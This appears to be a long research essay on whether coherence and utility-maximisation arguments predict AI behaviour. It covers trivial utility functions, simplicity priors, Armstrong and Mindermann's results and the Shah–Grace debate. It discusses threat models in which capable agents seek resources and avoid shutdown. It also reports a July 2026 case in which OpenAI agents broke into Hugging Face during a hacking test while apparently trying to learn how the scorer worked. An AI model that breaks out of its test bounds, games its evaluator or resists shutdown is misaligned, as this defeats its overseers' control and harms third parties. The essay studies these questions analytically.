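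Everitt and colleagues' theorem does refer to the utility function in its conclusion, which is that a realistic agent keeps acting optimally by its original one. But this excludes no behaviour if we can choose that function after seeing the behaviour. Suppose a program plays chess to win for a hundred moves, then rewrites itself and plays to lose. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the moves it makes, before and after the rewrite. The program acts optimally by this function throughout, so in the theorem's terms it has kept its objective, although we would naturally say that it abandoned it. The function also satisfies the conditions on values and self-modification, since it stays between 0 and 1 and depends only on the moves and the observations.

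The theorem is correct, and it gives a guarantee when a designer first writes down a utility function and then builds a realistic agent that is optimal for it. The substitution argument instead starts with a trained system and then attributes an objective to it. If that objective can be any utility function over histories and actions, we can't learn anything about what the system does from a theorem that covers all of those functions. Predicting its behavior requires either a theorem about a narrower class and a reason to think the learned objective belongs to it, or a theorem about most members of a class and a reason to think the learned objective is typical.

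### Whether any system has an objective

A system may still have an objective even though every policy is optimal for some trivial utility function. Another utility function may also fit the policy and describe it better. Similarly, we could describe a planet's motion by listing its position at every moment, but that list is no evidence against a simple law that predicts where the planet will go next.

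Suppose one chess program searches through possible moves for those most likely to win, and another looks up the first program's moves in a table. They have the same policy, so they have the same trivial utility function, but only the first is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The existence of a trivial utility function is therefore not evidence for or against a system having an objective of its own.

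A more substantial claim, such as that the red-door agent pursues red things, could turn out to be wrong when the agent is tested in a maze with blue doors. No result of that test would count against the trivial utility function, because it assigns maximum utility to whatever the agent does.

Shah thought that people would probably build goal-directed systems, and agreed that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent robot that only twitches. But these are claims about what people want from AI and how they will build it, and they need separate evidence.

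## Limiting what the utility function may depend on

The trivial utility function depends on the agent's action and on the whole history before it. If we forbid that dependence, some policies can no longer be uniquely optimal, and the claim that a system maximises a utility function rules some things out. How much it rules out depends on what the function may use instead, such as the state of the world at each moment or only a coarse description of the final outcome.

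The four-ending environment is too small to show this, because the agent chooses between A, B and C in only one place, and any choice there is optimal for some reward on endings.

### Adding a second junction

Now suppose an agent that continues reaches one of two junctions, left or right, with equal probability. Both junctions offer the same three endings.

```
start ── switch off ──> O
  │
  └── continue ──┬── 1/2 ──> left junction ───> A, B or C
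                 └── 1/2 ──> right junction ──> A, B or C
```

A policy now includes a choice among three endings at each junction, so there are nine possible pairs of choices. AB means choosing A at the left junction and B at the right. If the reward depends only on the ending, then AA is uniquely optimal when A has the highest reward, and the same goes for BB and CC. But AB can't be uniquely optimal, because A would need a higher reward than B at the left junction and a lower one at the right, and each ending has the same reward wherever the agent came from. The same argument rules out the other five pairs that mix endings.

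The mixed pairs can still be optimal if rewards tie. If A and B share the highest reward, then AA, AB, BA and BB are all optimal, and a constant reward makes all nine pairs optimal. So the limit has no effect unless we also require the policy to be uniquely optimal, or at least assume that no two endings have the same reward.

Other limits give other counts:

| The utility function may depend on | Pairs that can be uniquely optimal |
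|---|---|
| The history and the action | All nine |
| The state, if it includes a record of the junction | All nine |
| The ending | AA, BB, CC |
| Only whether the ending is C | CC |
| Only whether the agent is on or off | None |

The second row shows a problem with limiting utility to states. Suppose the road from the left junction is muddy, so an agent that takes it reaches its ending with mud on its wheels. Muddy A and clean A are then different states. A reward of 1 for muddy A and clean B, and 0 for everything else, makes AB uniquely optimal. Most real events leave some trace, so a full description of the world's present state includes much of its history. If we take a language model's state to be the text it has read and written so far, the state is the history, and the limit excludes nothing.

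When a reader suggested that an AI's utility function should depend only on states of the world, Rohin Shah similarly doubted that this would be enough unless the states were very coarse and included only the features that humans care about.

However, a description can also be too coarse. If utility depends only on whether the ending is C, then A and B always have equal utility. A system that reliably chooses A at both junctions is then not uniquely optimal for any permitted function, even though its behaviour is not strange. If utility depends only on whether the agent is on or off, we cannot use the claim that the agent maximises it to predict what the agent does at the junctions. A useful limit keeps only the differences that matter to the system, but we may not know which those are.

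Even a utility function that depends only on endings can fit an agent that doesn't care about endings. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives the example of an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Here it would choose AA, just as an agent that wants ending A would. To tell them apart, we would have to rename the actions at one of the junctions.

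### Measuring how much a limit excludes

One measure of a claim's content is the share of policies it excludes. With two junctions, requiring utility to depend only on endings excludes six of the nine pairs of choices, or two thirds. With ten junctions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of choices, and the same requirement excludes all but the three that choose the same ending everywhere. The claim therefore has far more content in an environment where the system has many opportunities to be inconsistent.

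Economists have developed measures like this to compare theories of choice. Reinhard Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, takes the share of observed cases that a theory gets right and subtracts the share of all possible cases that the theory allows. Suppose we test ten systems and nine choose the same ending at both junctions. The claim that they maximise a reward on endings allows three of the nine possible pairs of endings, so it scores 0.9 − 0.33 = 0.57. The claim that they maximise some utility function over histories is right about all ten systems, but it allows all nine pairs, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A bolder claim, that every system chooses AA, allows only one pair, so if four of the ten systems choose AA, it scores 0.4 − 0.11 = 0.29.

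*How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) instead measures how closely a theory can fit randomly generated data. A theory that fits almost any such data set is not very restrictive. The measure is the theory's average error on these data sets divided by that of a simple baseline, so 0 means the theory can fit anything and 1 means it does no better than the baseline.

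In our example, let the error be the number of junctions where the prediction is wrong. The best-fitting reward on endings makes no errors for three of the nine pairs and one error for each of the other six, so its average error for a random pair is 2/3. A baseline that always predicts AA has an average error of 4/3. The restrictiveness is therefore 1/2, which is lower than the excluded share of 2/3 because the best fit gets only one junction wrong for each excluded pair. Fudenberg and his colleagues report that some economic models with only a few parameters are very flexible. They also recommend measuring how well a theory fits real data, since a restrictive theory may be wrong.

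These numbers all depend on which possibilities we list and how we weight them. We also can't tell from them whether a claim excludes anything we wanted to know about. If we include the choice at the start, the environment has 18 deterministic policies. In the limit as γ approaches 1, six of them can be uniquely optimal after every history for a reward on endings. In these six, the agent continues or switches off, and would choose the same ending at both junctions. Three of the six switch off, so restricting the reward to endings excludes two thirds of the policies but leaves completely open whether the agent will switch off.

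Allowing utility to depend on actions can still affect a theorem about what *most* objectives favour. In the earlier environment with a single junction, for example, an agent that has switched off might still be able to issue one of three commands, none of which does anything. If utility may depend on actions, there are six complete histories to rank, three with the agent on and three with it off. The best of the six is an "off" history in half of all possible orders, so there is no majority in favour of continuing. If utility depends only on the ending, the three "off" histories are all just O, and continuing is optimal in three quarters of the orders, in line with Turner and colleagues' argument. Their majority therefore depends on utility ignoring differences that exist only in the record of the agent's actions.

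### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A limit may exclude objectives that people would want a system to have. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study rewards that depend only on the current step of a Markov decision process. They consider tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

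The two junctions give an example of the first kind of task. Suppose we want the agent to choose the same ending at both junctions but don't mind which one, so that AA, BB and CC are acceptable and the mixed pairs are not. We can let the reward depend on the junction as well as the choice. Between them, AA and BB involve choosing A and B at the left junction and A and B at the right. So do AB and BA. Since a policy's expected return is a weighted average over the two junctions, it follows that

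return(AA) + return(BB) = return(AB) + return(BA).

If AA and BB both did better than AB and BA, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward makes both consistent policies better than both mixed ones. A utility function over histories can't do this either, because the agent passes through only one junction per run, and the run doesn't show what it would have done at the other.

In other cases, memory helps. Suppose an agent on a circular track may go round in either direction but must not turn back. If going clockwise and going anticlockwise are both optimal for a Markov reward, then both steps are optimal at every point of the track, so turning back is optimal too. A reward that also depends on the previous step can express the task by giving 1 whenever the agent keeps its direction.

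This result is consistent with the trivial utility function, because the tasks that Markov rewards fail to express here involve several acceptable policies at once. A Markov reward can express any single pair of choices. For AB, it gives 1 for A at the left junction and 1 for B at the right. But the result does count against treating memoryless rewards as the only serious candidates for a learned objective. A developer may want a writing assistant to use either British or American spelling throughout a document, and the assistant may learn to do so. Rewards that depend only on the current word could not describe what it had learned.

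### When every choice is consistent

Philosophers met the same problem in the theory of rational choice. According to coherence arguments, someone whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory can lose things they value and get nothing in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the standard example. If you prefer an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, you would pay a little each time to swap your apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for the original apple, ending up with the same fruit and less money.

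With four endings there are six pairs to choose between, so an agent that always has a strict preference could show 2⁶ = 64 patterns of choice. The ban on circular preferences excludes the 40 that contain a cycle, leaving 24 that each correspond to a ranking of the endings.

But this assumes that A is the same outcome whether the alternative was B or C. If we treat "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" as different outcomes, each outcome appears in only one choice, so no cycle is possible and all 64 patterns are coherent. Redescribing outcomes this way is sometimes reasonable. As Grace points out, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been swindled by the airline, because they wanted a trip to Paris.

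The philosopher John Broome discusses a harder case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, because only the first is cowardly.

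If Maurice can always reply like this, nobody can ever have inconsistent preferences. Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Perhaps cowardice is such a difference and the colour of the travel agent's tie is not. Rationality must then sometimes require a person to be indifferent. Broome concludes that reason must demand more than consistency, because the demand for consistency has no content without limits on what we may prefer.

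Dreier, who had the same worry, points out that Maurice could never face a choice between the two versions of staying at home, because each version includes what the alternative was. No behaviour could therefore reveal a preference between them. Roughly, Dreier's solution is to ask the person whether they were really distinguishing the options. If they weren't, their preferences are inconsistent.

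Neither solution carries over easily to trained systems. Broome's concerns which differences it is rational to care about, but a network can respond to a difference that nobody has good reason to care about. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level because the coin had been there during training. To predict a system's behaviour, we need to know which differences it responds to, and we need evidence for this beyond the behaviour we're trying to explain. If a system chooses AB, we can say that it distinguishes muddy A from clean A, but if that choice is our only evidence, we have just described it again.

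### Shah and Grace on the pressure towards coherence

People who expect advanced AI to be dangerous usually assume that it will care about outcomes in the ordinary sense, not exact sequences of its own movements. Shah's essay is about whether coherence arguments can justify this assumption.

Shah mainly discusses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to this theorem, an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. The theorem holds whether the outcomes are states of the world or entire histories of the universe, and Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will depend only on states. He adds that without chance events the axioms require only that preferences be transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. In a later comment, he argued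 that a case for AI risk should also work in a deterministic universe, and that nobody could seriously derive a catastrophe from transitivity alone.

Shah thinks that limiting utility to outcomes is an empirical assumption that may well be true. He originally wrote in the title that coherence arguments "do not imply" goal-directed behaviour. The title now uses "entail" instead of "imply", which makes it clearer that he is denying a logical connection.

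One commenter complained that it was misleading to say that all behaviour maximises utility, because real systems have limited resources. Once we say what the resources are and what they are for, the theorems lead to claims that could turn out to be false, even about a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agreed, and said that the necessary assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system. He was objecting to arguments that assume only that the system is intelligent.

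Grace replied that coherence arguments may matter without ruling anything out, if they make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not just on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. She compared two couples sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay and talk, the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, so we should expect their car to move eventually.

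Her more realistic example is a software assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then pays $2 more for morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted this sequence of deals. But if it wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs these goals differently at different moments, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

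Grace expects such changes to make agents more consistent versions of what they already were. Suppose an agent is willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less, so it will also tend to pursue its goals more effectively.

According to AI Impacts, the pressure to become coherent works only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for it to matter, is motivated by that loss to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. Someone with power over the agent, such as its maker, might change them instead. AI Impacts says the pressure may often be too weak to matter, and Grace notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

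More importantly, this pressure does not limit what the utility function may depend on. Grace acknowledges that an agent which consistently values red balls at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no obvious pressure from within to change, since it isn't inconsistent. The same is true of an agent in the two-junction environment that prefers A after the left junction and B after the right. The pressure Grace describes makes agents with ordinary goals more consistent, but her argument has to assume that they begin with ordinary goals. She thinks they will, because AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. This may be true, but it is a claim about how people build and train AI.

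In the discussion of her essay, Grace suggested separating "weakly" having goals, which requires only some drive towards something some of the time, from "strongly" having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments can help explain how an agent gets from weak goals to strong ones. Shah accepted this. He was questioning the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals, so he and Grace disagreed less than it had seemed.

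Richard Ngo was less satisfied, and objected to Grace that nobody has explained what the internal preferences of a real agent are, and that a footnote in her essay resorts to defining them by the agent's behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character. We can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a proof that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would still be a considerable advance. Ngo agreed that they might be useful for that, but not for understanding how a liver works.

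I think Ngo's objection limits what we can conclude from the parked cars. We know the second couple has a conflict because we know what people are like and could listen to them argue. For a neural network, we would first need a way to identify its preferences.

### Whether training removes preferences over histories

In 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote some of the arguments Shah was criticising, replied that the objection about histories had missed the point, because his argument was about what training produces. An agent that pays a penny for each swap in a cycle of apples, bananas and cherries loses three cents every time it completes the cycle. Almost any reinforcement-learning environment that grades later outcomes will give lower grades to strategies that go in circles, and natural selection does something similar to animals. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference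 for a history full of circular trades, but Yudkowsky thinks training would "crush out" such preferences.

His example was the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. This does look more like pursuing an outcome than preferring particular keystrokes.

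Another commenter replied that the argument for danger needs two parts. The first is a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is an argument that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources, avoid shutdown and so on. Shah claimed only that coherence theorems don't supply the first part. Yudkowsky's argument about training is a good candidate for it, so it completes the original argument instead of refuting Shah. The commenter expects future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks that the lack of a proof gives people trying to make them safe an important opportunity.

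The commenter also described a school class with a pretend stock market. If the students only want the share prices to show funny numbers, they will leave obvious opportunities for profit everywhere. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money, and the students who trade consistently would then dominate the market. That is a fair point about markets, but it holds only because a market takes money away from people who waste it. For the same argument to apply to an AI system, something has to play that role.

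In training, the grades play that role, so it matters what they measure. Suppose the training reward in the two-junction environment is 1 for ending A and 0 for the others. AA then gets 1 on average and AB gets 1/2, so training should favour AA. If only one run in a hundred goes to the right junction, AB gets 0.99 and the pressure against it is much weaker. If no run ever goes there, AA, AB and AC all get the same grade, so the reward does not favour treating the two junctions alike. The system may still do so because its network responds to both in the same way, but the consistency then comes from the network's tendency to generalise.

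Developers also grade things other than later outcomes. If they penalise a model for breaking a promise, the grade depends on what the model said earlier, so two runs that end with the same finished program can get different grades. Such training rewards the model for acting as if history matters. So does rating each step of its reasoning, or penalising lies that don't affect the result. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for systems trained on long tasks and graded only on the result, and weaker for systems that get many of their grades for how they behave along the way.

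Even at its strongest, the argument is about which *policies* survive training. A system that has learned to choose AA still maximises its own trivial utility function. Training can give us a reason to expect that a reward on endings will describe the system's behaviour well, at least in situations like those it was trained in. I think this is a good enough reason to adopt the limit for a system that has reached the same endings by many different routes and was graded only on the endings. If that system chooses A at a junction, we should expect it to choose A at a new junction too, though we can be wrong.

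Shah is therefore right that the limit is an extra premise, and Yudkowsky gives a reason to accept it for some systems. But the premise is only that the system ranks endings, and the theorem about shutdown also requires an assumption about where O comes in that ranking. If training never included the option of switching off, its grades did not directly compare O with any other ending.

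## Preferring simple objectives

A reward on endings can describe an agent's choices at ten junctions in one short statement, such as "A is best", while the trivial utility function needs a separate entry for each junction. We could therefore allow any utility function, but attribute one to a system only if it shortens the description of the system's behaviour. This rule doesn't require deciding in advance what a system may care about.

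*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah's essay, proposes a test of this kind, under which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser. One program that predicts Shah's twitching robot just prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement with the highest trivial utility. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing more, so the robot fails the test. A chess program passes more easily, because assuming that it plays to win replaces a great deal of detail about its moves.

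The essay also has a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximiser. Shah replied that he had suggested something similar, but that it proves too much as an argument for AI risk. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the laptops had goals, and that may be the best model his relatives have, but it gives them no reason to worry that laptops will take over the world. Counting the bits in a program at least gives an answer that doesn't depend on how much a particular observer knows about computers.

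### Counting bits on a grid

Suppose an agent on an empty 10×10 grid can move up, down, left or right. It heads for one particular cell, where the run ends. Its policy assigns one of the four moves to each of the 100 cells. Each move takes 2 bits to specify, so a table of the policy takes 200 bits.

We can also describe the agent by its goal and a planner, a program that works out the best move from each cell. The goal is one of 100 cells, so it takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the planner takes 100 bits, the total is about 107 bits.

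The planner needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, because the agent can often reach the goal equally soon by going up first or across first. We can have it take the first of the best moves in the order up, down, left, right. Without such a rule, we would need another bit for each of the 81 cells outside the goal's row and column, and the total would rise to about 188 bits.

A saving of 93 bits is very unlikely to be luck. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible policies but fewer than 2¹⁰⁷ descriptions shorter than 107 bits, so at most one policy in 2⁹³, or about 10²⁸, can have a description that short. The trivial utility function, written as a table, saves nothing, because specifying one move in each cell takes 200 bits and the description must also include a planner.

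The result also depends on the size of the grid. On a 7×7 grid, the table takes only 98 bits and the goal and planner take 106, so an agent that heads just as directly for its goal would fail the test. On a 100×100 grid, the table takes 20,000 bits and the goal and planner take about 113.

But a mechanical description can be shorter than the table. If the goal is the top left corner, the agent follows the rule "go up if you can, otherwise go left", which might take 20 bits, fewer than either the table or the goal. Adding walls would favor the goal description, because the rule would need more and more exceptions, while a planner with access to the map would need no extra bits.

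A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, and a table of its outputs would need an entry for each. If the model has a billion parameters of 16 bits each, those parameters describe everything it does in 16 billion bits. Every network of that size therefore has a much shorter description than its table, whether or not it has a goal. So does its trivial utility function, which we can write as a short program that runs the network and gives 1 if the action matches the network's output.

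### Any objective fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this problem is general. They asked whether an AI system could work out what people want by watching them. People make mistakes, so the system has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes, so it doesn't have to be a good one. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

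"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, which makes the problem as easy as possible. Its first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, it is enough to choose the planner that outputs π for every reward function. An agent that always goes to the top left corner may therefore want to reach the bottom right and be hopeless at getting there. The second part of the theorem, which is true by definition, is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

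A natural response is to choose the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, and give three pairs that they call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 otherwise | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes |
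| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 otherwise | It hates exactly the moves it makes |

The reward function in the second row is the trivial utility function.

Suppose someone finds a short, sensible pair. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the sensible one, where c is a constant equal to the length of those instructions. The same argument applies to the simplest compatible pair, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

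Reversing both the planner and the reward adds even less complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour. For the grid agent, we would replace a planner that seeks the highest return with one that seeks the lowest, and a reward of 1 at the goal with −1. Most languages express "minimum" as briefly as "maximum", so simplicity hardly distinguishes an agent that wants to reach a cell from one that wants to avoid it but always does the worst thing for itself.

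Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the pair a sensible person would choose is much more complex than the simplest one. Describing human biases would take many numbers, such as how far an irrelevant figure changes the price someone will pay for chocolate. Ideas of what is rational differ between cultures, and one person's ideas change over time. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating what people want from their mistakes.

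These arguments are weaker than the theorems because they show only that a sensible pair is complex, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour must be very complex too. If people do act by reasoning about what they want, the sensible pair might be that shortest program, and the degenerate pairs would all be slightly longer.

We could make the same argument about physics, where we divide what happens into laws and initial conditions. A degenerate pair would combine empty space with a single law that specifies exactly the observed events. This is hardly a reason to give up on finding simple laws. But physics plausibly works by the same laws everywhere, and it is much less clear that a brain contains one reward function and one planner. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

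### Short programs for trivial utility functions

On the grid, the goal seemed to do much better than the trivial utility function, but only because we wrote the trivial utility function as a table. Once the policy has a short program, so does its trivial utility function. The program can run the planner with the goal, then give 1 if the agent's move matches and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the extra instructions take 20 bits, and a greedy planner that picks the highest immediate reward takes 15. These are the totals:

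| Description of the grid agent | Bits |
|---|---|
| Table of moves | 200 |
| Trivial utility function as a table, with the greedy planner | 215 |
| Goal, with the route planner | 107 |
| Reversed goal, with the reversed planner | about 109 |
| Trivial utility function as a program, with the greedy planner | 142 |

So the theorems do not contradict the grid example. Simplicity does distinguish a policy with a pattern from a random one, which has no short description. It is much less useful for choosing between different ways of dividing the same short program into a planner and an objective.

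The goal still has the shortest description in this table. If we weight each description by 2 to the power of minus its length, as Bayesians often do, a 35-bit advantage makes the goal about 34 billion times as probable as the trivial utility function, while a 2-bit advantage makes it only four times as probable as the reversed pair. But both gaps come from the assumed lengths of a few instructions, and they stay the same for any grid size. Armstrong and Mindermann treat such gaps as ties.

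The program for the trivial utility function also contains the goal cell. If that is the shortest program for the function, the goal is a useful part of the description, even though we could call something else the agent's objective.

### Requiring exact maximisation

Defenders of the substitution argument can reply that they never allowed the planner to vary. Their second premise is that the system's policy is optimal for its learned objective, so the planner must be exact maximisation. This rules out reversed planners and planners that ignore the reward. It even rules out a reward of 0 everywhere for the grid agent, because all moves would then tie and the fixed rule would send the agent up from every cell. A constant reward of −1 per step does fit, because runs end at the goal and the agent should finish as soon as it can. But the description of where runs end must then include the 6.6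 bits that pick out the goal cell.

The trivial utility function still fits the policy once we subtract 1 from every reward, which we need to do because runs end at the goal. But every objective now uses the same planner, so we only need to compare the objectives. The goal is simpler, at 6.6 bits, while the trivial utility function takes at least 27, even without counting the planner its program can call.

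This reply assumes something about the system that a preference for simplicity does not provide. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions about people "normative", because they concern what counts as approximately rational and we can't learn them from observation alone. Assuming that trained systems maximise exactly is also a problem, because they make mistakes.

Suppose the goal is the fifth cell in the top row. In three of the cells directly below it, the agent goes left instead of up, then climbs the next column and reaches the goal two steps late. The agent does what the planner would do in the other 97 of the 100 cells, but its policy isn't optimal for the 6.6-bit goal.

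A policy that takes a longer route to the goal needs a different objective to be optimal, but adding a bonus for its wrong moves doesn't work. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, an agent six steps below the goal gets 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 by going straight there and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430 by going left and taking the longer route. A bonus of 0.11 for going left raises the value of the longer route to 0.540, which beats going straight. But the agent could also step left, step back and collect the bonus again, forever, which is worth 0.11/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.579. Any bonus large enough to make the wrong move worthwhile also makes this loop the best option, so an optimal agent never reaches the goal.

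A penalty of −1 for being in the cell just above each of the three does work. The agent goes left to avoid that cell, and the tie-breaking rule keeps all its other moves the same. Each penalised cell adds 6.6 bits, so the objective grows from 6.6 bits to 26.6. Fourteen such exceptions would use up almost all the saving over the table.

Alternatively, we can keep the original goal and say that the agent makes mistakes. If the planner makes a random wrong move in 3% of cells, recording which cells those are and what the agent does there takes about 24 bits, or about 31 with the goal included. Saying that the agent dislikes three cells takes 26.6 bits. We can't tell from such a small difference whether the agent dislikes three cells or makes three mistakes, and a slightly different way of listing the exceptions could reverse it. But the substitution argument works only if the agent dislikes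 those cells, because if they are mistakes, the policy is not optimal for the agent's goal.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* gives a similar example, a robot whose program finds things that look blue and shoots them with a laser. We might say that the robot minimises blue, then add an exception for holograms when that doesn't quite fit. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve, meaning that we keep adjusting the description to match the observations instead of finding what produced them.

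### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, allow for mistakes and compare goals with mechanical rules rather than with a table. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by the utility function it optimises. They start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability, then use Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour.

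They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which allowed 4²⁴ deterministic rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and chose a best move except for an unknown proportion of errors. In the table below, a lower score means the description predicted the moves better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring description by about 2.7.

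| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The route to the blue balloon gives almost 100,000 to 1, even though the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the inefficiency. For the random moves, a uniform guess would score 138.6, so neither description is useful.

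The triangle also counted as a device when it followed the walls, because "turn when there is a wall in front" is a simpler explanation than saying it wanted to avoid them.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to the green one. The device scored 64.5 and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device. But an agent whose goal could occasionally change scored 30.3, which made the triangle look very much like an agent. The triangle made the same moves in both comparisons. This illustrates Rajcic and Søgaard's point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural measures depend on how we formalise goals and agents.

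The results also depend on the short list of goals. The list did not include "make exactly these moves", so the method could not select the trivial utility function. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

A system can pass this kind of test without searching for anything. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network can play well by responding directly to the position. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while the goal description, "it wants to win", is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat if it's too cold", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the temperature near the setting".

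### Choosing a language

All these bit counts depend on the language we write the descriptions in. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* treats this as a minor problem, because switching languages changes a system's bit count by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This result, the invariance theorem, is the usual reason for treating Kolmogorov complexity as objective.

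Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that the constant can matter. If we fix two languages, the complexities per symbol that they assign converge as sequences get longer. But for a particular sequence, we can choose two languages that make the difference between its complexities as large as we like.

Whether the grid agent passes the test depends on the description language. In a language with a built-in command for finding routes, the planner might take 5 bits, and the agent would pass on a 4×4 grid. In a language without arithmetic, the planner might take 400 bits, and the agent would fail even on a 10×10 grid. On a large enough grid the agent passes in either language, because the table grows with the grid and the planner's description does not. But a larger grid doesn't help us choose between the goal and the trivial utility function, since the difference in their description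 lengths never grows.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their results fail in some languages, such as one in which the string "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair requires an extremely long string. They therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps from any pair to the degenerate ones are short to describe. They admit that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

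Someone who wants simplicity to favour ordinary goals could choose a language in which ordinary goals are short. If the language has a word for "door", for example, goals about doors are short to describe. But choosing the language this way comes close to assuming what the system cares about, which simplicity was supposed to help us find out. As Sterkenburg puts it, simplicity is relative to a way of measuring description length, just as high probability is relative to a probability distribution.

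### Counting computing time as well

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every object, so we can rarely be sure that a description is the shortest. We might also care about how long a program takes to run, especially if we want it to describe a real system that has to act quickly.

Counting running time penalizes the trivial utility function, but the size of the penalty depends on the measure. To choose among four actions, a greedy planner has to compute the reward for each, so it runs the whole policy four times. One standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so taking four times as long adds only 2 bits. Another measure adds the running time itself, which makes the penalty much larger.

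Armstrong and Mindermann argue that neither measure solves the problem. The pair with zero reward takes about as long to run as the policy, because its planner doesn't use the reward. The other two degenerate pairs can also be fast if the planner has access to the reward function's code, because it can then detect that the code only checks the action against a policy, and run that policy once.

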